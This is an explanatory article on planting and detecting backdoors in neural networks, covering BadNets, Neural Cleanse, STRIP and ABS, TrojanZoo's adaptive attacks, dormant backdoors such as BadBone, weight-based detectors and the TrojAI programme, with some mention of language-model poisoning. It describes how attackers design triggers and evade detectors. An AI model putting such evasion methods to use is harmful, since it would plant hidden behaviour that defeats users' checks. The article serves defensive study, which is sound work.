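# Hiding and detecting backdoors in neural networks, and which side has the advantage

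## What a backdoor is and what each side can see

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Researchers also call this a trojan. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a date, or a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Research on backdoors grew quickly from 2017, first on image classifiers and later on large language models. Much of it has been a contest between people who design backdoors and people who design ways to find them.

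Backdoors are hard to find because a neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. An auditor who suspects a planted rule in ordinary software can at least read the source code, but a network's weights contain no line specifying how the model responds to a stop sign.

### A sticker on a stop sign

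Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a road-sign detector on 8,612 American photographs with three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). To create the backdoor, they added altered copies in which a stop sign bore a small yellow square and the label "speed limit". A detector trained without the altered copies averaged 90.0% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the backdoored one averaged 89.3%. With the yellow square in place, the backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

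The averages hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A user who checked each class might have wondered about the 82.9%, but without a version of the model that has no backdoor to compare it with, that figure looks like an ordinary weakness.

Gu and colleagues also gave a general definition. Let P(x) equal 1 if input x has the trigger and 0 if it does not, where the trigger can be any property of the input. The attacker wants a model that meets two conditions. First, its accuracy on the user's own test data must reach a*, the level at which the user accepts the model. Second, its output must differ from an honest model's output in the way the attacker has chosen for every x with P(x) = 1. Routine testing fails because a test set without triggers checks only the first condition, which the attacker has made sure the model meets.

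Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. To make an adversarial example, the attacker searches for an alteration that exploits a weakness already present in an honestly trained model, and is limited to what the search finds. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker plants the weakness and can freely choose the trigger, such as an office sticker. Garg (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, describes an adversarial example as a small change to a normal input, and shows that a small change to a model's normal weights canFcreate a backdoor.

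The line between planted backdoors and natural weaknesses is less clear in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, found that models often pick up "natural" trojans by themselves. These are shortcuts in the training data, such as the association of cows with grass, and an attacker can potentially exploit them much like planted triggers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a related result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Finding a trigger-like weakness therefore does not by itself show that somebody planted it.

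### Three ways in

An attacker can poison the training data, control the training, or edit the weights of a finished model. The *BadNets* paper already named all three.

Data poisoning requires the least access. The attacker needs only to get samples into a dataset that someone else will train on, and to be able to present the trigger later, when the model is in use. The attacker may never see the model. In a stricter variant, clean-label poisoning, the attacker also cannot choose the samples' labels. NIST notes that this usually takes more poisoned samples but considers it more realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that users often download public datasets and open pre-trained models for further training, which exposes them both to poisoned data and to models that already contain a backdoor.

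An attacker who controls training is in a stronger position. This could be a cloud service that trains models for customers, or anyone who publishes a pre-trained model. Such an attacker sees the data, sets the training objective, and can add goals to it, such as making the backdoored model resemble a clean one. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It assumes that the attacker controls training but, after release, has no control over the weights or the deployment and can only send queries like everyone else.

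Direct editing requires the model file and permission to change it, but no training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, reported attack success of at least 96% on four image tasks, with a drop in accuracy of about 3%.

Some surveys give longer lists. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) adds software libraries and hardware. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for language models, includes attacks that use doctored examples of reasoning in the prompt. An attack made entirely through the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it is a different problem from hiding something in the parameters.

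### What the defender holds

The same model can be easy or hopeless to check, depending on what the person checking it has to hand.

| The defender holds | Typical case | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A customer of a hosted model | Measuring accuracy and trying out suspected triggers |
| The weights | Anyone who downloads an open model | Statistics on the weights, inspection of internal activations, a search for triggers by optimisation |
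| The weights and a trusted original | A firm that receives a modified version of a known model | Checkpoint comparison: subtracting the original's weights and examining the difference |
| A collection of comparable models, some clean and some backdoored | A testing laboratory | Training a classifier that judges new models |
| The training data | The organisation that trained the model | Finding and discarding poisoned samples |
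| The live inputs | The operator of a deployed model | Screening each input on arrival |

Defenders have different combinations of these resources, and the combinations can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. An operator may see every live input but none of the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* assumes that the defender has the weights, the live inputs and perhaps a few verified clean samples, because the defender usually hosts the model. It also assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger or what it sets off. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a defence for language models that reason step by step, lets the defender retrain the model but not see users' prompts at run time.

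Buyers most often lack the training data. TrojAI left data-based defences out of its scope because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and see little or nothing of the training. Collections of comparable models are also scarce, because they are expensive to produce. NIST observes that one well-known detector that relies on such a collection requires thousands of models trained for the purpose. This is feasible for small image classifiers, but it is very hard to imagine anyone paying to do it for a large language model.

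### Four different jobs

"Detecting backdoors" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

Judging a model means deciding whether it is clean or backdoored before anyone deploys it. A defender can also try to recover the trigger, usually by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a change to the input that behaves like a trigger. A recovered trigger is better evidence than a verdict alone, because anyone can add it to clean inputs and see how the model responds. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a test platform for image backdoors, includes five methods that inspect models. Four produce a candidate trigger along with the verdict, and one gives only the verdict. The platform measures the overlap between the recovered and true triggers separately, because a detector can correctly identify a backdoored model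 but recover the wrong trigger.

The operator is responsible for flagging triggered inputs at run time. This does not require determining in advance whether the model has a backdoor, but it has to work the first time the attacker uses the trigger, because a single use may be enough for the attack to succeed.

The remaining job is to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Critical-CoT*, for example, the defender retrains the model without knowing the trigger, its target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. How well this kind of treatment works depends heavily on the attack. When Pang and colleagues retrained all layers of backdoored classifiers on clean data, the success rate of the plain *BadNets* attack fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, but that of an attack designed to survive retraining fell only from 100% to 95.3%. They also tried altering the inputs instead of the model. Shrinking each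 image and enlarging it again to blur any trigger lowered a *BadNets* success rate of 93.3% by 2.2 percentage points. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender who has reduced the threat still cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Measuring success on both sides

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the yellow square, the attack success rate was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%.

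A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. For a run-time filter, the same terms refer to inputs instead of models, so a filter with a 5% false positive rate raises 50,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million clean queries daily.

Most detectors output a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of backdoored models flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models flagged. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Theoretical papers tend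 to use the distinguishing advantage, which is the absolute difference between the two rates, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They take the absolute value because a detector that is reliably wrong becomes a good one if the user reverses its outputs.

These figures aren't enough to judge how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 in some repository has a backdoor, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 models, it will flag on average 0.9 backdoored ones and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, clean ones, so about 1.8% of its alarms (0.9 / 50.85) will be correct. Yet the detector's advantage is 0.85, which looks excellent, and about 95% of its alarms would be correct in a benchmark where half the models had backdoors.

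For half of the alarms in the repository to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A stricter threshold can be more useful than a high advantage. A detector that catches 50% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 0.05% of clean ones has an advantage of about 0.5, but half of its alarms are correct. An alarm from the original detector is still useful because it raises the probability of a backdoor about eighteenfold, which can help an auditor decide which models to put through a more demanding test.

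Nobody knows how common planted backdoors are. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and mislabelled ransomware on the VirusTotal service. All three involved systems that kept learning from public input, and in NIST's account none had a secret trigger. The short list may mean that planted backdoors are rare, or that people rarely find them.

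### The balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance for backdoors is how hard they are for an attacker to hide compared with how hard they are for a defender to detect. Hiding a backdoor can reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs or the attack's success rate, and it can take extra computation or the access that a subtler method requires. Detection requires computation, access, clean samples or reference models, and time spent on false alarms.

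Attackers seem to lose little accuracy when they plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Pang and colleagues kept the loss of accuracy on clean inputs below 3% and measured how attack success rose as that loss grew. For every attack they plotted, a small loss of accuracy brought a disproportionately large gain in success. However, those backdoors did not also have to evade a detector, which may require a larger sacrifice.

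Larger models make backdoors harder to detect, and can also make them more expensive to plant. TrojAI's teams found that statistical analysis of weights is fast and takes little computation. It works best on small models but degrades badly on large ones, where the trace of the trojan becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion held up better as models grew, but needed much more computation. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. That judgement covers only the methods the programme knew, so better ones may exist. An attacker who has to train a large model to plant a backdoor must pay for the training, but one who poisons public data can avoid this because the victim trains the model.

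The advantage also depends on which side moves last. A detector that catches every known attack may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and designs the backdoor to evade it. Pang and colleagues found most individual defences vulnerable in this way. Hong and colleagues go further and argue that no complete defence against hand-edited weights will exist, just as no tool can automatically find and remove every malicious fragment in a compiled program. They would rather have the trainer supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was done honestly. They argue by analogy, but showing that no efficient test can find a backdoor requires exact definitions and a proof, which cryptographers began to supply a year later.

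But the defender sometimes moves last. Once the weights are public, the attacker cannot revise them, and anyone who kept a copy can scan it with detectors developed after the release. A malicious vendor can reduce this risk by shipping regular updates, which can change the backdoor, or by giving customers only query access, which keeps them from scanning the weights.

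## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

A defender who has only the weights and some clean images can still search for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to do this that later detectors extended and later attacks tried to evade. It relies on the trigger being a shortcut to the attacker's chosen label. Getting a clean traffic-sign classifier to label every sign a speed limit takes a large alteration to the images, but if the classifier has a backdoor for that label, adding a small square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for a label that an unusually small alteration can produce across all images.

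### How Neural Cleanse works

The method treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target. For a target label t, an optimiser looks for a single alteration that sends clean images of every other label to t. The alteration has two parts. The pattern Δ is a set of colours, one for each pixel, and the mask m is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how far the pattern replaces the original. An image x becomes

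x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so a pixel with m = 0 stays as it was and a pixel with m = 1 takes the pattern's colour. The optimiser adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

where f is the classifier, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns label t with confidence, and |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its values. A solid 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The first term rewards alterations that work and the second rewards small ones. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the candidate trigger succeeds on more than 99% of the clean images.

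This gives one candidate trigger per label, and the defender checks whether any is abnormally small. The check uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the triggers' norms from their median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its trigger's norm from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The method counts a label as infected if its trigger's norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

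Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and the search returns norms of 14, 52, 58, 64, 70, 76 and 85. The median is 64. The distances from it are 50, 12, 6, 0, 6, 12 and 21, and their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 12. The first label has an index of 50 / (1.4826 × 12) = 2.8, so the defender flags it. With the mean and sample standard deviation, it would have scored just under 2 and passed, because its extreme norm inflates the standard deviation. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the first label had a norm of 40, the median and the MAD would be unchanged, but the index would be 1.3 and the model would pass.

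### The results in 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers. They built four with the *BadNets* method, to classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces from two datasets. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that used a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models were all below 2.

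In the four *BadNets* models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly like it. On traffic signs, its norm was 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. In the other two models, the search found a different pattern elsewhere in the image that still set off the backdoor. In one case, this pattern had a norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. A model can respond to many patterns besides the one the attacker chose, and the search returns the most compact one it can find.

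In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the infected label and 23 uninfected ones. Wang and colleagues considered this harmless, because those labels were easier to reach and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. False flags matter more to someone who only wants to know whether to reject the model, since one flagged label is enough to reject it. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the median by chance, and a clean model with ten labels would raise a false alarm about one time in five. None of the clean models tested did so, but there were only a handful of them.

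The search took 14.6 seconds per label on that model, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for all labels, then finishing it only for 100 suspicious labels and 100 random ones, cut the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest face models, with 2,622 labels, a full search could take 17 days.

### Triggers that break the assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, is the same for every input, and works on inputs of every label, and that most labels are not targets. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions, and Wang and colleagues tried several violations themselves.

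Neural Cleanse tested its detection method on 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, enlarging the white square used as the trigger from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Beyond 14×14, about a fifth of the image, the method missed the backdoor because the trigger it reconstructed for the infected label no longer had an unusually small norm. The limit depends on how much an image must be changed for the model to assign it one of the other labels. In a model that distinguished 1,283 faces, the method still detected triggers that covered 39% of the image. The paper also notes that people notice large triggers more easily.

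That objection doesn't apply to a blended trigger, where the attacker mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The formula for x′ can represent this exactly, with a mask value of, for example, 0.2 at every pixel. But the norm of that mask is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a solid 14×14 square. The optimiser might find a pattern with a smaller norm that also works, as it did with the face models, but such a pattern may not exist. Making the trigger fainter can also make an attack less successful. In tests with small patches by Pang and colleagues, most attacks weakened sharply once the trigger was more than 60% transparent, though two attacks that optimise the model more thoroughly still succeeded every time at 80%.

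A warped trigger bends the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its colour from somewhere nearby. The change at each pixel depends on the image, but Δ is one fixed set of colours, so no choice of m and Δ can reproduce the trigger. The same is true of input-dependent triggers, where a generator network draws a new pattern for each image. In both cases, Neural Cleanse can succeed only if the model also happens to respond to some small fixed patch.

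A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain labels. For example, it might make a classifier read stop signs as speed limits but leave every other sign alone. The search misses such a trigger because it looks for a small alteration that works on all the other labels at once. Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target labels instead, which succeeded on the one classifier they tried, a digit classifier. This multiplies the work by the number of labels, so at the same speed per search, the 5.2 hours for 1,283 faces would become about nine months. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would reduce the factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but left its evaluation to future work.

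An attacker can also infect many labels, so that a label whose trigger has a small norm is no longer an outlier. On traffic signs, the outlier test struggled once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. The search still recovered the triggers, and a person who looked through them could have become suspicious. The rule for judging from the norms whether a model has a backdoor had failed, which is easier to fix than a search that cannot represent the trigger at all.

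### Searching beyond pixels

Later detectors mostly still reconstructed a trigger but changed where they looked for it. FeatureRE, from 2022, adds a constraint on the network's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute from an image. It relies on the premise that triggered images have features that lie close together, even when the trigger is a change of style that looks different in every picture. The detector can therefore search for a transformation that moves images' features into such a region, and the transformation need not be a small patch.

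UNICORN (2023) generalises the mask by learning to convert images into another space and back, and applying a mask and pattern in that space. A change that affects every pixel may be compact in the right space, much as a constant hum throughout a recording appears as a single spike in its frequency spectrum.

BTI-DBF and BAN, both from 2024, start from the harmless features. BTI-DBF first finds the internal features that the model needs to classify clean images correctly, then searches for input changes that preserve those features and disturb the rest, where a backdoor is more likely to be. BAN also perturbs the neurons in the direction that most damages the model's accuracy, on the premise that a backdoored model under this noise tends to predict the attacker's target label.

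TRODO, also from 2024, looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It takes images unlike anything in the training data, which a classifier should treat with low confidence, and measures how easily small changes raise that confidence. A backdoored model has blind spots where this is unusually easy. The test doesn't depend on which labels the attacker connected, so it is less hindered by source-specific backdoors and backdoors with many targets.

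Each of these methods replaces an assumption about the trigger's appearance with one about how a backdoor affects the network internally. This works better against attackers who choose an unusual trigger but otherwise train the model normally. However, an attacker who controls training can also shape the internal features to try to make the new assumption false.

### Attackers who know the detector

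Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo, a platform for testing several detectors against the same attacks. One detector, ABS, stimulates individual neurons to find any that push every input towards one label, then tries to construct a trigger that activates them. Another, STRIP, is a run-time filter that mixes each incoming image with clean ones. If the incoming image contains a strong trigger, the mixtures all tend to get the same label.

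The table shows averages over ten backdoored models per attack. The Neural Cleanse and ABS figures are the anomaly index of the target label, for which the usual threshold is 2. The STRIP figure is the share of triggered inputs flagged at a 5% false positive rate.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, with a fixed patch | 3.08 | 3.02 | 7% |
| Training that makes triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network | 2.67 | 8.45 | 7% |
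| A backdoor designed to survive retraining | 2.12 | 2.88 | 91% |
| Joint optimisation of trigger and model | 1.66 | 3.15 | 99% |
| An extra module added to the network | 0.04 | not applicable | 10% |

The fourth attack gets past Neural Cleanse because optimising the trigger and the model together distorts the model less. The resulting triggers are so dominant that STRIP catches almost all of them. The reverse is true of *BadNets*. The added module defeats Neural Cleanse completely, but anyone who compares the network's architecture with its specification would notice it. DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, two other inspection methods in the same test, scored below 2 on every attack, including plain *BadNets*.

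None of this required the attacker to study a particular detector. In the December 2020 version of their paper, Pang and colleagues also adapted the joint-optimisation attack to each of four defences: STRIP, ABS, a method that cleans inputs, and one that retrains the model. The adapted attack did better against all four. With a 6×6 trigger, it cut STRIP's true positive rate by more than 0.85. One attack against four defences is a narrow basis for their conclusion that most defences are vulnerable to adaptive attackers, though the four come from different families.

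Hong and colleagues inserted backdoors by editing a model's weights by hand instead of training it. These backdoors, which they tested on four architectures, also evaded many detection and removal methods. Training a backdoor into a model leaves side effects that the attacker doesn't fully choose, and detectors such as ABS look for them. An attacker who sets the weights directly can choose which neurons carry the backdoor and how strongly they respond.

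### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

Another way to evade a scan is to keep the backdoor inactive during the scan. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed such a backdoor for visual prompt learning, a way to reuse a large image model with little computation. The user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a coloured border to add to every image. The border steers the model towards the new task, and a fixed table translates the model's old labels into new ones.

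The attacker supplies the model and trains it so that the backdoor works only when an image has both a learned border and the trigger. After the user adapted one standard network to sort small pictures into ten classes, 98.7% of triggered images received the attacker's label, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Before adaptation, 0.10% of triggered images received the target label, the same share as in a clean model.

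Yang and colleagues scanned six such models, made by applying two versions of the attack to each of three networks. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, below the threshold of 2, and ABS classified all six as clean. A third detector, MNTD, which is trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models, flagged the two models based on one of the networks.

Yang and colleagues explain the misses by dormancy, but they scanned the adapted models with the border in place. Only the trigger was missing, and Neural Cleanse and ABS try to reconstruct the trigger, so something else must have contributed. For three of the six models, a possible explanation is that the attack was untargeted. It moved each triggered image to the next class, so no single label could be reached with an unusually small change, and Neural Cleanse would not be expected to find an outlier. The other three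 are harder to explain. Each had one target label and a plain white 10×10 square as its trigger, in 224×224 images, which is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was built to find. The border itself may have interfered with the search. Yang and colleagues did not scan an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor in the same adapted set-up, which could have helped rule this out.

The attack also changes the network's accuracy in ways a user could notice. Accuracy on the original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%, while accuracy on the new task rose from 51.6% to 91.0% because the attacker had trained the model on similar pictures. A user who knew what this network normally achieves with a learned border would have good reason to be suspicious of the 91%, though other users might just be pleased with it.

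The extra accuracy also affects how to interpret one of Yang and colleagues' removal tests. On a smaller network, a method called CLP removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%. They count this as a failure because the model was no longer useful. But a clean version of that network reaches only 54.1% with a learned border, so most of the accuracy lost to CLP was accuracy that an honest supplier's model would not have had.

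The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user's task will be, and the user has to follow the recommended translation of labels. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the user adapted it to the ten classes of ordinary pictures, the attack success rate was still 79.3%, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, which is close to guessing and too low for anyone to deploy the model.

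Other attacks use the same delay but rely on more common kinds of adaptation. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that users do on their own data, strengthens a backdoor that existing detectors can miss beforehand. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that lie dormant until the user compresses the model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. A defender can scan the model again after every such step, in the form in which it will run. This helps only if the scanner can find the backdoor once it is active, and the *BadBone* results suggest that it may not.

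### Whether several detectors are better than one

Using Neural Cleanse and STRIP together clearly helps against attackers who don't adapt. Neural Cleanse detects the *BadNets* models whose triggers STRIP misses, and STRIP detects the triggers of the jointly optimised models that Neural Cleanse misses. To evade both, an attacker would need a trigger that is strong enough to work but not so dominant that it still works when the input is blended with other images. The model would also need to have no label that can be reached with an unusually small change to the input.

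There is much less evidence about adaptive attackers. The December 2020 version of the TrojanZoo paper claims that integrating complementary defences "significantly enhances defense robustness", but supports this with only one pair, STRIP and ABS. ABS detected the model produced by the attack that Pang and colleagues had adapted to STRIP. Their explanation is that training the model to ignore faint triggers, which lets the attacker evade STRIP, also makes the model look more abnormal to ABS.

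This attacker had prepared for only one of the two detectors. ABS also reported backdoors in all ten classes, although the attacker had planted only one. In the same paper, ABS gave almost the same result for models that had undergone a standard repair, retraining to give correct labels despite the trigger. ABS may therefore have reacted to the side effects of retraining rather than to the planted backdoor. If so, it would also flag models without backdoors that had been retrained in a similar way. The abstract of the 2022 version still says that adaptive attacks can often evade individual defences, but it no longer includes the claim about combining them.

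Combining detectors can also produce more false alarms. If two detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and make their errors independently, rejecting a model when either one flags it raises the rate to 9.75%. With five detectors, the rate is 22.6%. Requiring all of them to flag the model reduces false alarms, but an attacker then needs to evade only one. Computation is a smaller obstacle. Neural Cleanse and ABS each took about half an hour per model in TrojanZoo's tests on small classifiers.

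Combining detectors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Neural Cleanse and ABS both end by optimising an input pattern, and neither flagged any of the six *BadBone* models. Three of the detectors in this section also failed on Sparse Backdoor, a later attack that makes sparse changes to wide layers. Adding another detector of the same type would probably have helped little in either case. A scan of the weights, a run-time filter and a check of accuracy against a known clean model have less in common, and the accuracy check would have been harder for the *BadBone* attacker to evade than Neural Cleanse or ABS.

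On this evidence, combining detectors makes the attacker's job harder but does not restore the defender's advantage. The attacker has to satisfy more constraints at once, which may require more computation, a more visible trigger or some loss of accuracy. None of these studies showed that the constraints conflict so badly that no backdoor can meet them all. An experiment that optimised an attack against STRIP and ABS together, and measured how much success and clean accuracy the attacker had to give up, could change this judgement.

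## Detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models

Neural Cleanse and its successors each rely on an assumption about how backdoors behave. A defender can avoid making one by treating detection as supervised learning. The defender trains many models, plants backdoors in about half of them, takes the same measurements of each, and fits a classifier that predicts from the measurements whether a model has a backdoor. The classifier can use any difference between the two groups, including ones that nobody has explained.

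### Answers or weights

MNTD, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, sends the same inputs to every model and uses a small classifier to classify the model as clean or backdoored from its outputs. The inputs start as random noise, and training tunes them together with the classifier to separate the two groups. The defender needs only query access to the suspect model. To keep the classifier from learning to detect only one kind of attack, the defender chooses the backdoors in the training models at random, varying the trigger's shape, pattern and transparency, the share of poisoned training data and the target label.

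Other detectors measure a model's weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on image classifiers in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. The average size of the weights separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. But when a standard classifier was given the size of each block of weights separately, it judged 64% of unseen models correctly. Huster and colleagues could not say why these measurements should reveal a backdoor.

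### A linear classifier worked through

Their own detector is a weighted sum of individual model weights. It needs a collection of models with the same architecture, so that each weight in one model has a counterpart in all the others. If all the models were fine-tuned from the same public original, the defender subtracts the original's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. The defender also divides each block of weights by its standard deviation to make models of different scales comparable.

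A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far more than the defender has models, so the defender must discard most of the weights. The defender first fits a trial classifier to each block separately and keeps the 25 blocks whose classifiers work best on held-out models. Within those blocks, the defender computes each weight's AUROC as a detector on its own and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5. An AUROC near 0 is as useful as one near 1 because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient.

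This invented example has three clean models, three backdoored ones and three weights. The AUROC is the share of the nine clean-backdoored pairs in which the backdoored model has the higher value.

| Weight | Values in clean models | Values in backdoored models | AUROC | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.06 |
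| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0/9 = 0 | 0.50 |

The defender drops B and fits a logistic regression to A and C, which turns their weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_A · A + w_C · C + b))

Suppose the fit gives w_A = 4, w_C = −6 and b = −0.5. A new model with A = 0.4 and C = −0.1 has a sum of 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.7, so the detector's estimated probability of a backdoor is 85%.

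Six models would be far too few in practice. A weight unrelated to the backdoor has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating three clean models from three backdoored ones, so among a million such weights, about 100,000 would look as good as C. With 25 models of each kind, the chance falls to about 1 in 60 trillion. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models to work well.

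Models trained from random starting weights are also hard to compare, because the units in a hidden layer can change places, along with their connections, without affecting what the network computes. Two networks may therefore have learned the same thing but store it in different positions, which makes comparing them weight by weight meaningless. To avoid this problem, Huster and colleagues sort the values in each block from smallest to largest. This discards the positions but keeps the distribution of values, which is the same for every arrangement of the units. Sorting loses useful information when the models derive from the same original, because their units then tend to stay in place. In one question-answering test, it lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.81.

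### The public tests

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, the IARPA programme. Reese and colleagues report that its test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, in 27 datasets. The models ranged from tiny networks for computer-security tasks to language models with 9 billion parameters. In a typical round, competitors received labelled models to train a detector on and then submitted the detector as software. NIST ran it on hidden test models, on machines with no network connection. The programme wanted automatic detectors, so it withheld the test models to keep researchers from examining them by hand.

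Huster and colleagues entered the same linear method in six rounds, while most competitors tailored theirs to each round. The table gives AUROC on the hidden test models.

| Round | Task | Training models | Linear detector | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
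| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulated world | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A detector can rank models well but still give poor probabilities. TrojAI also scored entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors. A detector that assigns every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. The linear detector also scored 0.69 in round 16, despite its AUROC of 0.89, while the best other entry scored 0.06. An auditor could have used the linear detector to decide which models to examine first, but should not have relied on its probabilities.

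The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used a similar format with backdoors designed to evade detection. It had four image tasks, each with 250 labelled models trained from random starting weights. Huster and colleagues later tested their method on these models. The organisers had not released the labels of the test models, so they repeatedly held out a tenth of the labelled ones, and their figures are not competition scores. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.00 for one set of everyday pictures, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. For a second set of everyday pictures, it was 1.00 with or without sorting. In the 2023 edition, competitors received a backdoored language model and the outputs that the attacker wanted, and had to recover the triggers.

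### What a high score proves

A high AUROC in these tests shows that a detector can tell one population of clean models from one population of backdoored models. In most rounds, the organisers made the training and test models in the same way. A real defender has to guess how an attacker would make a backdoored model. The defender also has to guess how honest developers train their models, since an unusual but clean model may resemble the backdoored models in the detector's training set more than the clean ones.

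Round 13 tested this directly, using test models that had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. The linear detector fell to 0.52, close to guessing. According to Huster and colleagues, only one entry exceeded 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. They also found that detectors built for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text, and that adapting them took significant work.

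Changing only the trigger may be less damaging. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing-image classifiers, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. They fitted the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when the weights were sorted, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they were not. The two kinds of backdoor evidently leave some trace in common. But the same people planted both using the same training set-up, so the experiment does not show that a different method of attack, such as editing weights by hand, would leave the same trace.

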